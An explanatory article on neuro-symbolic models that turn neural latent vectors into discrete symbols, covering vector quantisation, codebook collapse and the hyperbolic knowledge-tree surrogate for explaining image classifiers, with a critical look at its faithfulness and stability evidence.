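# Neuro-symbolic models that turn a neural network's latent space into discrete symbols

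## How a continuous latent space becomes a set of symbols

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which operate on explicit facts and rules. One family of these models gets its symbols from inside a neural network. The network represents an image or a sound as vectors, which are ordered lists of continuous numbers that people cannot interpret. The model replaces each vector with an entry from a finite learned list, combines the entries into more abstract symbols, and applies rules or search to those symbols to reach an answer.

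The wider field goes back to the 1940s, but most of its growth is recent. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Saker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counted 43 papers on the subject at five leading AI conferences between 2011 and 2020, 40 of them from 2017 or later. In 13 of the 43, a neural network passed its output to a symbolic reasoner.

### The latent space and why it is hard to read

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs match the examples well enough. The encoder is the group of layers that turns an input into vectors that represent it, and the latent space is the space that contains these vectors. An image encoder commonly produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of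 the image. In a classifier, the remaining layers turn these vectors into a class label. In an autoencoder, a second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the input from them.

A coordinate of a latent vector, or neuron, is convenient when it stands for just one property of the input, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that some neurons in image models do this, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

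The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the latent space. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature at full strength also makes each neighbour register at about 31 per cent. The network can tolerate this interference because sparse features rarely occur together and its non-linear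 functions filter out some of the noise.

Larger networks have far more room for superposition, because a space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, compares a network in superposition to a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron has a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. Theorists still use the idea. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes networks with far fewer active features than neurons on any one input, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. If networks do store features this way, nobody can recover them by reading a latent vector one coordinate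 at a time.

Symbolic methods, by contrast, use rules that a person can read and a program can apply without any training, such as "every square is a rectangle". Saker and colleagues list provable correctness and the ease of adding expert knowledge among the strengths of symbolic methods, and trainability from raw data and tolerance of faulty data among those of neural networks. Converting one kind of representation into the other is difficult. *Bridging the Gap* (Zhang and Sheng, 2024) reviewed 191 neuro-symbolic studies and identified the mismatch between the two representations as a frequent limit on performance. In 188 of those studies, the internal representation suited either the network or the logic, and only three had one that supported both. An entry in a learned list could support both, since it is a vector that a network can compute with and a numbered item that a rule can refer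 to.

In *Emergence of Machine Language*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) expect discrete symbols to improve interpretability, generalisation and robustness together. Without using any human language, they trained two networks on a game in which one describes an image in a string of symbols and the other uses the string to pick the image out of five. The second network picked correctly in 77 to 97 per cent of test rounds, depending on the dataset, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Discrete strings can evidently carry a good deal of information about an image, but the score doesn't show whether a person could read them.

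### Vector quantisation step by step

Vector quantisation replaces a continuous vector with the nearest entry in a finite list. It began in signal processing and entered deep learning through *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), which presented the VQ-VAE (vector quantised variational autoencoder). The VQ-VAE is an autoencoder with an extra step between the encoder and the decoder. Along with its weights, it learns a codebook, which is a list of K vectors called codes. When the encoder produces a vector z, the model finds the nearest code e and passes e to the decoder in place of z.

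Take a codebook with three codes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a latent vector (0.8, 0.3). The squared distance to a code is the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates:

- to (1, 0): 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13
- to (0, 1): 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13
- to (−1, 0): 1.8² + 0.3² = 3.33

The model replaces the vector with the nearest code, (1, 0). The decoder never receives the difference between the two, which has a length of √0.13, or about 0.36. Every other vector closest to (1, 0) gets the same replacement, so the codebook divides the latent space into cells and erases all variation within each cell. For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, van den Oord and colleagues used a grid of 32 by 32 latent vectors and 512 codes. Each code can be identified with nine bits, so the grid took up about 43 times fewer bits than the raw pixels. The rebuilt pictures looked only slightly blurrier than the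 originals.

On its own, choosing the nearest code prevents the encoder from learning from the decoder's errors. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how the error would change if each number inside the network changed slightly. A slight change to (0.8, 0.3) leaves (1, 0) the nearest code, so the decoder's input stays the same and the gradient is zero. At the border between two cells, the decoder's input jumps, so no gradient exists.

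The straight-through estimator gets around this by ignoring the choice of code during the backward pass. It copies the gradient at the decoder's input, unchanged, to the encoder's output. Suppose the decoder would do better with a smaller first coordinate. The encoder then learns to lower its own first coordinate, and once that falls from 0.8 to below 0.3, the nearest code becomes (0, 1). The copied gradient is strictly speaking wrong, because it is computed at (1, 0) but applied at (0.8, 0.3). *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the estimates as biased but effective.

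This shortcut bypasses the codebook, so the codes themselves learn nothing from the decoder's errors. For that reason van den Oord and colleagues trained the whole model on a sum of three terms:

reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The reconstruction error measures how far the decoder's output lies from the original input. The middle term, the codebook loss, pulls the chosen code towards the encoder's vector. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's vector towards the code; without it, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codes could follow. The weight β was 0.25 in the original experiments, and results hardly varied for values between 0.1 and 2.0. In the example, the codebook loss is 0.13 and the weighted commitment loss about 0.03. A training step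 of size 0.1 on the codebook loss moves the code from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.06), which reduces its distance to the encoder's vector from 0.36 to 0.29. The step leaves the two codes that were not chosen unchanged.

Many later models drop the codebook loss and set each code to a running average of the vectors assigned to it. This amounts to an online version of k-means, a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to their nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points.

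The VQ-VAE mattered because it came close to matching continuous models, while earlier discrete models had lagged well behind them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, van den Oord and colleagues estimated that their model needed 4.67 bits per colour value. The same architecture with continuous latents needed 4.51 bits, and an earlier method for training discrete latents needed 5.14.

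### Codebook collapse

Training updates only the chosen codes, so a code with no vectors assigned to it gets no update and may stay unused for the rest of training. When this happens to a large part of the codebook, it is called codebook collapse. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) lists it as a longstanding challenge that can be particularly severe with large codebooks. Besides blurring images, collapse limits the number of symbols available to a model that reasons over them. If only 40 of 512 codes are in use, the model has only 40 symbols, and inputs that should have different symbols end up sharing one.

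*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the movement of the encoder. Each training step changes the encoder's weights, which shifts the latent vectors of all inputs, including those not used in that step. Suppose that an image sits at (−0.6, 0.1), where its nearest code is (−1, 0), and that updates for other images move it to (−0.3, 0.5). Its squared distance to (−1, 0) is now 0.74, against 0.34 to (0, 1). The image has changed cells, and (−1, 0), which has not moved, may no longer be the nearest code to any image. If this account is correct, larger training batches should reduce collapse, because more codes receive updates in the early steps. The paper's experiments support this prediction. It also proposes two repairs. One moves unchosen codes towards the encoder's vector too, with a pull that weakens with distance. The other passes the entire codebook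 through a small network, so that all the codes shift together. On 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, both brought nearly the whole codebook into use and improved reconstruction.

*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) emphasizes a different cause, the initial placement of the codes. The nearest-code rule does not guarantee that every cell will contain a vector, and the outcome depends heavily on how well the initial codes match the distribution of the encoder's outputs. This account is compatible with the one based on drift, because a bad start leaves some cells empty from the beginning and drift can empty others later. The two causes suggest different repairs. The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that reset dead codes, tie all codes together through a shared transformation, or soften the choice of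 code into a weighted mixture during training, as well as penalties that encourage fuller use of the codebook. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that even a simple reset, which replaces idle codes with averages of recent encoder outputs, improved reconstructions from two different architectures. Lu and colleagues point out, however, that methods with codebook usage close to 100 per cent still differ considerably in their final performance.

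### Other ways to discretise

A latent representation can also consist of binary variables, each on or off. With n of them, a model can represent 2ⁿ combinations, and a logical reasoner can treat each variable as a statement that is true or false. Gumbel-softmax is one way to train them. The encoder gives a probability for each option. The method adds random noise to the logarithms of these probabilities, divides by a number called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a high temperature the output is a blend of the options, and gradients can flow through it. Training then lowers the temperature until the blend is almost a pure choice. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 stay the same at a temperature of 1, become 0.84 and 0.16 at 0.5, and reach 0.9998 and 0.0002 at 0.1. Van den Oord and colleagues note that the gradients are biased at the start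 of training and very noisy towards the end. They also tried a related scheme that gradually hardens a soft choice, but it failed because the decoder learned to undo the blending, so no quantisation took place.

Finite scalar quantisation replaces the learned codebook with a fixed grid. In *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023), the encoder outputs only a few coordinates, usually fewer than ten. A squashing function confines each coordinate to a small range, and the model rounds the result to a whole number. Three levels in each of three dimensions give 27 codes. In two dimensions with three levels each, the vector (0.8, 0.3) becomes roughly (0.66, 0.29) after squashing and (1, 0) after rounding. The straight-through estimator carries gradients past the rounding, and because the codes are fixed, the model needs no codebook or commitment losses. Mentzer and colleagues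 compared the method with vector quantisation in an image generator, using about a thousand codes for each. Finite scalar quantisation used 100 per cent of its codes and vector quantisation 81 per cent, while image quality was almost identical. *From Principles to Applications* (2025) covers a more drastic variant, lookup-free quantisation, which keeps only the sign of each coordinate. A fixed grid adapts less well to the data than a learned codebook, and its codes are combinations of the same few scales, so they can't each stand for a separate feature as learned codes can.

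Residual quantisation keeps the learned codebook but applies the procedure several times. After choosing the first code, the model quantises the remainder with a second codebook, and continues for as many stages as it needs. In the running example, the first code leaves a remainder of (−0.2, 0.3). If a second codebook contains (−0.25, 0.25), the two codes add up to (0.75, 0.25), and the error drops from 0.36 to 0.07. Eight codebooks of 256 codes store only 2,048 vectors but allow 2⁶⁴ combinations. Collapse can still occur at every stage. Later codes are also harder to interpret, because they correct the earlier ones and may have no meaning apart from them.

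The simplest option is to train the network without a codebook and cluster its latent vectors afterwards, for instance with k-means. This leaves the original network unchanged, which is an advantage if the purpose is to explain it. Because the encoder is frozen, its vectors also cannot drift away from codes and leave them unused; Lu and colleagues prove that the k-means solution is stable in this case. However, the encoder was not trained to place its vectors close to a small number of points, so rounding each vector to its cluster centre may introduce large errors. Some work on image compression therefore quantises a trained autoencoder and then trains the whole network a little further.

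As of 2025 and 2026, learned vector quantisation is still the common reference, and the continuing papers on codebook collapse show that people still use it. Li and colleagues report a preference for residual quantisation in audio, where extra stages allow a variable bit rate, and a recent move towards fixed codebooks in vision, because they train stably. Some of these fixed codebooks use binary codes, but they get them by taking signs, without Gumbel noise. Gumbel-softmax is still an alternative to the straight-through estimator, and k-means mostly serves to initialise a codebook. These preferences come largely from models that generate images and sound or convert them into input for language models, where reconstruction quality matters a great deal but does not measure whether a person can name what a code represents.

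### From codes to symbols

A code is an entry in a list. It becomes a symbol when rules, search or a further layer of abstraction operate on it, alone or with other codes. Discretising a latent space, abstracting its codes into higher-level symbols and reasoning over those symbols are therefore separate steps, although descriptions of these models often treat them as one. In *Robust Hierarchical Symbolic Explanations in Hyperbolic Space for Image Classification*, Santhirasekaram, Kori and colleagues (2023) perform all three in what they call a knowledge tree. Vector quantisation produces the codes, learned yes-or-no links merge them into higher-level symbols (in their illustration, a cat's eyes and nose become a cat's face), and a chain of these links leads to the class.

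The steps can fail independently. A codebook may put two different things into one cell, the links may merge codes that have nothing in common, and a reasoner may draw valid conclusions from symbols that are wrong. Success at one step is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. For example, van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on recorded speech and matched each of its 128 codes to the phoneme that most often went with it. The match was right 49.3 per cent of the time, against 7.2 per cent for codes that carried no information. The codes clearly contained some information about phonemes, although training used no phoneme labels, but treating them as phonemes would have been wrong about half the time. The model also had no rules that operated on the codes.

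Models also differ in whether their symbols explain another network's predictions or their own. A surrogate model learns to imitate an existing network so that people can explain that network. The knowledge tree is a surrogate that Santhirasekaram and colleagues trained to reproduce an image classifier's predictions, and its distillation accuracy measures how well it does so. A stand-alone model uses its symbols to make its own predictions.

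This difference affects what counts as a good explanation. Interpretability is how easily a person can understand a model's representations and the steps it takes. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. A surrogate might agree with a classifier on every test image and attribute the label "cat" to ears and whiskers, even though the classifier relied on the sofa in the background. That explanation would be interpretable but unfaithful. Generalisation is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder because the new inputs differ systematically from the old ones, as drawings of cats do from photographs. Saker and colleagues associated 25 of the 43 papers in their survey with interpretability and only eight with out-of-distribution inputs.

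Researchers disagree about what to do with learned symbols. Some build surrogates, such as the knowledge tree, to explain a trained network that still makes the predictions. Others put codebooks inside the network, so that its computation must pass through a limited set of codes. A third group replaces part of the network with a symbolic reasoner, and the resulting stand-alone model classifies or plans with the symbols it has learned. A fourth group rejects hard discretisation and looks for interpretable features that vary continuously in strength, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations using a few active features.

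## Symbols as an explanation of a trained classifier

The main advantage of a surrogate is that it leaves the network it explains unchanged. A hospital that has tested an x-ray classifier can keep using it, with the same accuracy and known errors, while a second model supplies the explanations. Making the classifier itself compute with symbols would mean training a different network, which the hospital would have to test again. Distillation also doesn't need labelled images, because the surrogate learns from the classifier's predictions.

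Symbols could also improve on the usual explanations of image classifiers. Many of these are heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to the prediction. A heatmap might highlight a cat's ears and nose, but it doesn't show how these combine into a face, or how the face leads to the label "cat". Santhirasekaram, Kori and colleagues (2022) tried to extract such intermediate steps from a trained classifier in *Hierarchical Symbolic Reasoning in Hyperbolic Space for Deep Discriminative Models*. They called the result an abstraction tree and tested it on two image datasets. In the 2023 version, they renamed it the knowledge tree and tested it on four datasets.

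### From latent vectors to a class

The method splits a trained classifier into its encoder, here called the feature extractor, and its remaining layers, the feature classifier. Santhirasekaram and colleagues freeze the feature extractor and replace the feature classifier with the knowledge tree.

A small added layer compresses the latent vectors, from 64 channels to 8 in the experiments on handwritten digits. The model then quantises the vectors with a Euclidean codebook trained with the straight-through estimator. Each choice of code amounts to a claim that a certain symbol exists in the image. The rest of the tree lies in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies, but quantising directly in that space was much less stable.

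A linear layer then reduces the codes to a few dimensions, and the exponential map moves them into hyperbolic space. The symbols lie in the Poincaré ball, a version of that space that fits infinite distances inside a ball of radius 1. The map keeps a vector's direction and changes its length from r to tanh(r), so a length of 1 becomes 0.76 and a length of 3 becomes 0.995. The mapped codes form the lowest level of the tree.

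The model builds each higher level by merging symbols from the level below. A table of binary weights links each pair of neighbouring levels, with a 1 where a lower symbol is part of a higher one and a 0 elsewhere. The model transforms the lower symbols with a linear layer adapted to hyperbolic space, then computes each higher symbol as a weighted combination of the lower symbols linked to it. Training therefore changes higher symbols only indirectly, by updating the lowest-level codes, the linear layers between levels and the links.

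Ordinary gradient training changes parameters by small amounts, but a binary link has only two possible values. The optimiser therefore keeps a running average of each link's gradient, to which a new gradient contributes 0.04 per cent. It flips the link when the average is larger in size than a threshold and has the sign that favours a flip.

To classify an image, the model maps each quantised vector to the nearest symbol at the lowest level, then maps that symbol to the nearest one at the next level, and so on to the top. A final linear layer converts the top-level symbols into class scores. The experiments used three levels, with 128, 32 and 4 symbols for the digits. Each latent vector follows a path through the levels, and the distinct paths make up the explanation of the image.

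So far the symbols are only numbered vectors. To show what part of an image each one covers, Santhirasekaram and colleagues train a decoder to rebuild the image from its codes, blocking the decoder's gradients so that it cannot influence the surrogate. They pick a symbol, find the lowest-level symbols linked to it, set their features to zero and decode again. The part of the image that changes is what the symbol covers. In their examples, top-level symbols cover a whole digit and lower ones cover smaller regions of it. They leave naming the symbols in terms people understand to later work with domain experts.

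The tree replaces only a small part of the network. In the digit classifier, the frozen feature extractor contains seven convolutional blocks, while the feature classifier only averages their output and applies one linear layer. Almost all of the network's computation happens before the first symbol appears, so the tree doesn't explain how the network detects the features that the symbols stand for.

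### What a symbol chain asserts

Santhirasekaram and colleagues write each path as a logical rule, which they call a chain rule. It uses two relations: ex(x, a) means that symbol a exists in image x, and pf(b, a) means that a is part of b. For a tree with three levels, a symbol chain from a low-level symbol a through b and c to class y has the form

class(y, x) ← pf(y, c) ∧ pf(c, b) ∧ pf(b, a) ∧ ex(x, a)

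The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". Image x belongs to class y if a exists in the image, a is part of b, b is part of c, and c is part of y.

A small example from the paper has three low-level symbols, s1, s2 and s3, two higher ones, t1 and t2, and two classes. Symbols s1 and s2 merge into t1, which leads to class 0, while s2 and s3 merge into t2, which leads to class 1. This gives four chains:

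- class(0, x) ← pf(0, t1) ∧ pf(t1, s1) ∧ ex(x, s1)
- class(0, x) ← pf(0, t1) ∧ pf(t1, s2) ∧ ex(x, s2)
- class(1, x) ← pf(1, t2) ∧ pf(t2, s2) ∧ ex(x, s2)
- class(1, x) ← pf(1, t2) ∧ pf(t2, s3) ∧ ex(x, s3)

Symbol s2 has two parents, so the structure is not strictly a tree. The rules also imply that any image containing s2 belongs to both classes, although each image has only one label. The surrogate avoids this contradiction because it does not use the rules to classify images. It moves each vector to the nearer of t1 and t2, and the final linear layer then weighs all the vectors together. A chain is useful as a record of the route a vector took, but it is not a sufficient condition for the class.

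Larger trees share symbols too. For N classes, the method aims for as few as ⌊log₂N + 1⌋ top-level symbols, or four for the ten digits, so a class has to correspond to a combination of symbols. In the published explanations, an image of a 2 uses top-level symbols 0 and 3, a 3 uses 0, 1 and 2, and a 9 uses 0 and 2. Because the 3 uses both of the 9's symbols, only the absence of symbol 1 or the weights in the last layer can distinguish the 9 from the 3, and a chain can't express either.

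The method can also rank chains by uncertainty. Santhirasekaram and colleagues calculate each chain's uncertainty score from the distances between an image's features and the symbols chosen for them, multiplying along the chain. A user could then look first at the chains whose symbols fit the image most closely.

### The training loss

The surrogate learns by minimising a sum of three terms:

L_total = L_dist + L_quant + L_Poincaré

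The distillation loss, L_dist, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and the surrogate's. If the classifier predicts "cat" and the surrogate gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the probability is 0.4, the loss is 0.92. The loss doesn't use the true label, so the surrogate also learns to copy the classifier's mistakes, which a good explanation of the classifier should reproduce.

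The quantisation loss, L_quant, consists of the codebook and commitment terms of the VQ-VAE. The sum contains no reconstruction error, because including it would make the symbols suit the decoder's images as well as the classifier's predictions.

The Poincaré loss arranges the symbols so that distances reflect links:

L_Poincaré = Σ e^d(u, v) / Σ e^d(u, v′)

The distance d is hyperbolic. The sum in the numerator covers all linked pairs, and the sum in the denominator covers all unlinked pairs. With one linked pair at distance 1 and one unlinked pair at distance 3, the loss is e/e³, or about 0.14. If both pairs are at distance 2, the loss rises to 1. Training therefore moves linked symbols closer together and unlinked symbols farther apart.

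### Why hyperbolic space suits a hierarchy

The number of branches in a hierarchy grows exponentially with depth. Suppose that every node of a tree has two children and that the tree is drawn with its root at the centre and one unit of distance between levels. The tenth level has 1,024 nodes. On a flat sheet, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63, which leaves 0.06 units for each node. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, the circumference is 2π sinh(10), or about 69,200, which leaves 68 units for each node. The survey *Hyperbolic Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2023) describes hyperbolic space as a continuous version of a tree and warns of large distortion when a hierarchy is fitted into Euclidean space.

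The standard formula for distance in the Poincaré ball, as Piękos, Kayal and Karatzoglou (2025), in *Hyperbolic Residual Quantization*, give it for curvature −1, is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Santhirasekaram and colleagues print the Poincaré distance formula without the arcosh, which would put every point at a distance of 1 from itself. Leaving it out would not change which symbol is nearest, because arcosh preserves order, but it would make the exponentials in the Poincaré loss much larger.

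The denominator shrinks as points approach the edge of the ball, so distances there become very large. The points (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are 1.68 apart by the direct route and 2.20 apart through the centre, so the direct route is 76 per cent as long. For (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), the distances are 5.20 and 5.89, or 88 per cent. In flat space the figure would be 71 per cent at any distance from the centre. In a tree, the only route from one branch to another is through a common ancestor, and hyperbolic space gets closer to this towards the edge. Abstract symbols can therefore sit near the centre, where there is little room, and the many specific ones near the edge.

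*Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Colombo and Ayoughi, 2026) reports a theorem that any tree can be embedded in two hyperbolic dimensions with arbitrarily little distortion, whereas Euclidean space needs a number of dimensions that grows with the number of nodes. The theorem does not cover structures in which symbols have several parents. In the two-class example, the Poincaré loss pulls s2 towards both t1 and t2 while pushing t1 and t2 apart. Only experiments can show how well hyperbolic space accommodates such conflicts.

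### Hyperbolic against Euclidean embeddings

Santhirasekaram and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on MNIST (handwritten digits), AFHQ (animal faces), STL10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) and MIMIC (chest x-rays). The classifiers had accuracies of 98, 98, 97 and 81 per cent. For each classifier, they compared trees that used hyperbolic symbols with trees that used Euclidean ones, in 2, 4 and 16 dimensions.

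Besides distillation accuracy, they measured how much the image regions covered by the lowest-level symbols overlap. The Dice score for two regions is twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas. It is 0 for separate regions and 1 for identical ones. In the table, the hyperbolic result comes first in each pair.

| Dataset | Distillation accuracy, 2 dim. | 4 dim. | 16 dim. | Overlap, 2 dim. | 4 dim. | 16 dim. |
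|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.23 / 0.33 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
| AFHQ | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.21 / 0.31 | 0.17 / 0.28 |
| STL10 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.41 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| MIMIC | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.32 |

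Hyperbolic symbols gave better distillation accuracy than Euclidean ones in all twelve comparisons. The lead was 7 to 12 percentage points in two dimensions but only 1 to 4 points in 16. A 16-dimensional Euclidean tree also beat a two-dimensional hyperbolic one on every dataset. Since 16 dimensions are few for a neural network, the practical benefit is largest for plotting the symbols in two dimensions. The smaller gaps are less certain because the published results have no error bars and scores vary by several points with codebook size. Choosing those sizes takes repeated trials, which Santhirasekaram and colleagues acknowledge makes the method less practical.

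The overlap results show a similar pattern. Hyperbolic geometry cut the overlap from 0.72 to 0.46 on AFHQ in two dimensions but made no difference on MIMIC in 16 dimensions. The two-dimensional figures are harder to interpret because the regions come from the decoder, and Santhirasekaram and colleagues note that two-dimensional symbols make the decoder's pictures very blurry. Blur alone could make regions overlap. A low score shows only that symbols cover different places, so two halves of an arbitrary blob would also score zero.

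### Later work on hyperbolic quantisation

Unlike the knowledge tree, several later models put their codebooks directly into hyperbolic space. *GGBall* (2025), which generates graphs, keeps its whole codebook inside the Poincaré ball and finds the nearest code by hyperbolic distance. To stabilise training, it updates codes with a hyperbolic running average and replaces those that fall out of use.

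Colombo and Ayoughi explain why simpler attempts are unstable. They studied residual quantisation, which subtracts one code after another and later adds the codes back together. In hyperbolic space the order of addition matters: (0.5, 0) plus (0, 0.5) is about (0.59, 0.35), while the reverse sum is about (0.35, 0.59). Grouping matters too, so the codes may not add up to the original vector, and the error grows with the number of stages. The straight-through estimator is also a problem because it copies gradients as if lengths were the same everywhere. In fact, the factor that converts ordinary lengths to hyperbolic ones is 2 at the centre of the ball, about 10.5 at a radius of 0.9 and about 100 at 0.99. The paper's fix regroups the additions so that each one exactly undoes a subtraction, and it sends a single rescaled gradient from the final sum to the encoder.

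The choice of geometry also involved a trade-off. On two sets of images, Euclidean codes reconstructed the input best, and the hyperbolic versions had errors 19 to 36 per cent higher. But for photographs of 100 kinds of object, the repaired hyperbolic model's codes better reflected the 20 broader groups to which those kinds belong. It scored 0.087 and the Euclidean model scored 0.048, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recovery. Although the relative gain is large, both models recovered very little of the hierarchy.

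Results are stronger when training uses a known hierarchy. Piękos and colleagues encoded 82,115 English nouns as strings of codes and trained a second model to predict a more general word for each, such as "animal" for "dog". With four stages of 256 codes in four dimensions, the top ten predictions included the correct word 79.3 per cent of the time for hyperbolic codes and 73.5 per cent for Euclidean ones. In 32 dimensions, the figures were 79.2 and 67.3 per cent. The gap widened with more dimensions, whereas in the knowledge tree it mostly narrowed, so a shortage of dimensions cannot fully explain the hyperbolic advantage. In recommending products and films, where the hierarchy was only implicit, most gains were below 5 per cent and one measure fell slightly.

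These studies support the knowledge tree only indirectly. The hierarchies of nouns and object groups consist of is-a relations (a dog is an animal), while the tree's links are meant to be part-of relations (an ear is part of a face). None of the later models explains a trained classifier, so they also don't show whether a surrogate with better geometry more accurately describes the network it imitates.

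### Stability under noise

An explanation that changes completely when a few pixels change is hard to trust. Santhirasekaram and colleagues added noise to images at strengths of 1, 5, 10 and 30 per cent and measured how much the tree's heatmaps varied. They compared the tree with four established explanation methods. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of an image, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and GradCAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer.

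Under Gaussian noise on MNIST, the average variance was 0.000001 for the tree, compared with 0.236 for LIME, 0.535 for DeepLIFT, 0.923 for SHAP and 1.477 for GradCAM. Under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the variance on STL10 reached 66 for GradCAM and 0.000002 for the tree. Results with Poisson noise were similar.

Ratios of this size are weak evidence of the quality of the explanations. The variance of a heatmap depends on its units, and Santhirasekaram and colleagues do not report putting the five methods on a common scale. Quantisation also guarantees some stability, because noise that leaves every latent vector in its codebook cell does not change the decoder's picture. The test used heatmaps for the top level of the tree, where the digit classifier has only four symbols.

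The more important issue is whether stability is evidence of faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measured the two separately. Sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Infidelity concerns explanations that give each input feature a weight, and it measures how badly those weights predict the effect of a substantial change I to the input x:

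infidelity = average of (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Here f is the model and Φ is the list of weights. Consider a model with two inputs that outputs three times the first and ignores the second. The correct weights are (3, 0), but a bad explanation always gives (1, 1). Reducing the first input by 1 lowers the output by 3, but the bad explanation predicts a drop of 1, a squared error of 4. Reducing the second input by 1 doesn't change the output, but the bad explanation again predicts a drop of 1, a squared error of 1. The bad explanation's infidelity is the average of these errors, 2.5, while the correct weights have an infidelity of 0. Neither explanation changes with the input, so both are perfectly stable and a noise test gives them the same score. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation with no content is the most stable one possible.

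Stability can count against an explanation. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the robustness of the model it explains, and that a robust model gets robust explanations automatically. For other models, according to the summary of their talk on SlidesLive (2023), making an explanation more robust may make it less faithful. If 30 per cent noise changes a classifier's predictions, a faithful explanation should change too. Santhirasekaram and colleagues do not report how often noise changed their classifiers' predictions, so the tree's stability might mean that the classifier is stable or that the tree fails to show the classifier's instability.

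Stability and fidelity can also improve together. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing, which averages explanations over nearby inputs, usually improved both. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise concludes that the two need not conflict. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), goes further and argues that robust, reproducible interpretations may eventually yield faithfulness. By reproducible, they mean that an interpretation also holds for inputs unlike the training data. In their example, a neuron appears to respond to doctors because every doctor in the training data is a man. Only different data can reveal whether it responds to doctors or to men, so adding noise to the pixels would not settle the question.

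A more direct test is to blot out the part of the image that a symbol covers. If that part is a cat's ears and the ears matter to the classifier, its score for "cat" should fall. The knowledge tree's decoder already produces a picture without the symbol, but Santhirasekaram and colleagues only display that picture and do not feed it back to the classifier. Lee and colleagues repeat an older criticism that heatmaps often help researchers' intuition without yielding claims that could be refuted. A symbol chain could meet that objection if researchers stated in advance which removals should change the classifier's prediction.

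### Where the surrogate and the classifier disagree

Distillation accuracy is the most direct evidence that the tree is related to the classifier. Comparing a surrogate's outputs with the original model's is standard practice, and the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 works that do it. If distillation accuracy is the share of images on which the tree and the classifier agree, then in the best hyperbolic results they disagree on about 1 per cent of images for MNIST, 2 per cent for AFHQ, 12 per cent for STL10 and 16 per cent for MIMIC.

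On those images the chains lead to a class that the classifier did not choose, so they cannot explain its decision. They explain the surrogate's decision, which is often wrong. The STL10 classifier errs on only 3 per cent of images. If that figure and the 12 per cent refer to the same test images, the classifier is right in at least three quarters of the disagreements.

A user could compare the two labels and discard the explanation whenever they differ, but that would leave about one chest x-ray in six unexplained. Nobody has tested this here, but disagreements may well be concentrated among ambiguous images, which are the ones a radiologist would most want explained. An overall average can also hide poor agreement on a rare class. *Unifying VXAI* describes versions of the measure for single classes and single rules. The single-rule version would suit symbol chains, where it would give the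 share of images containing a chain that the classifier assigns to that chain's class.

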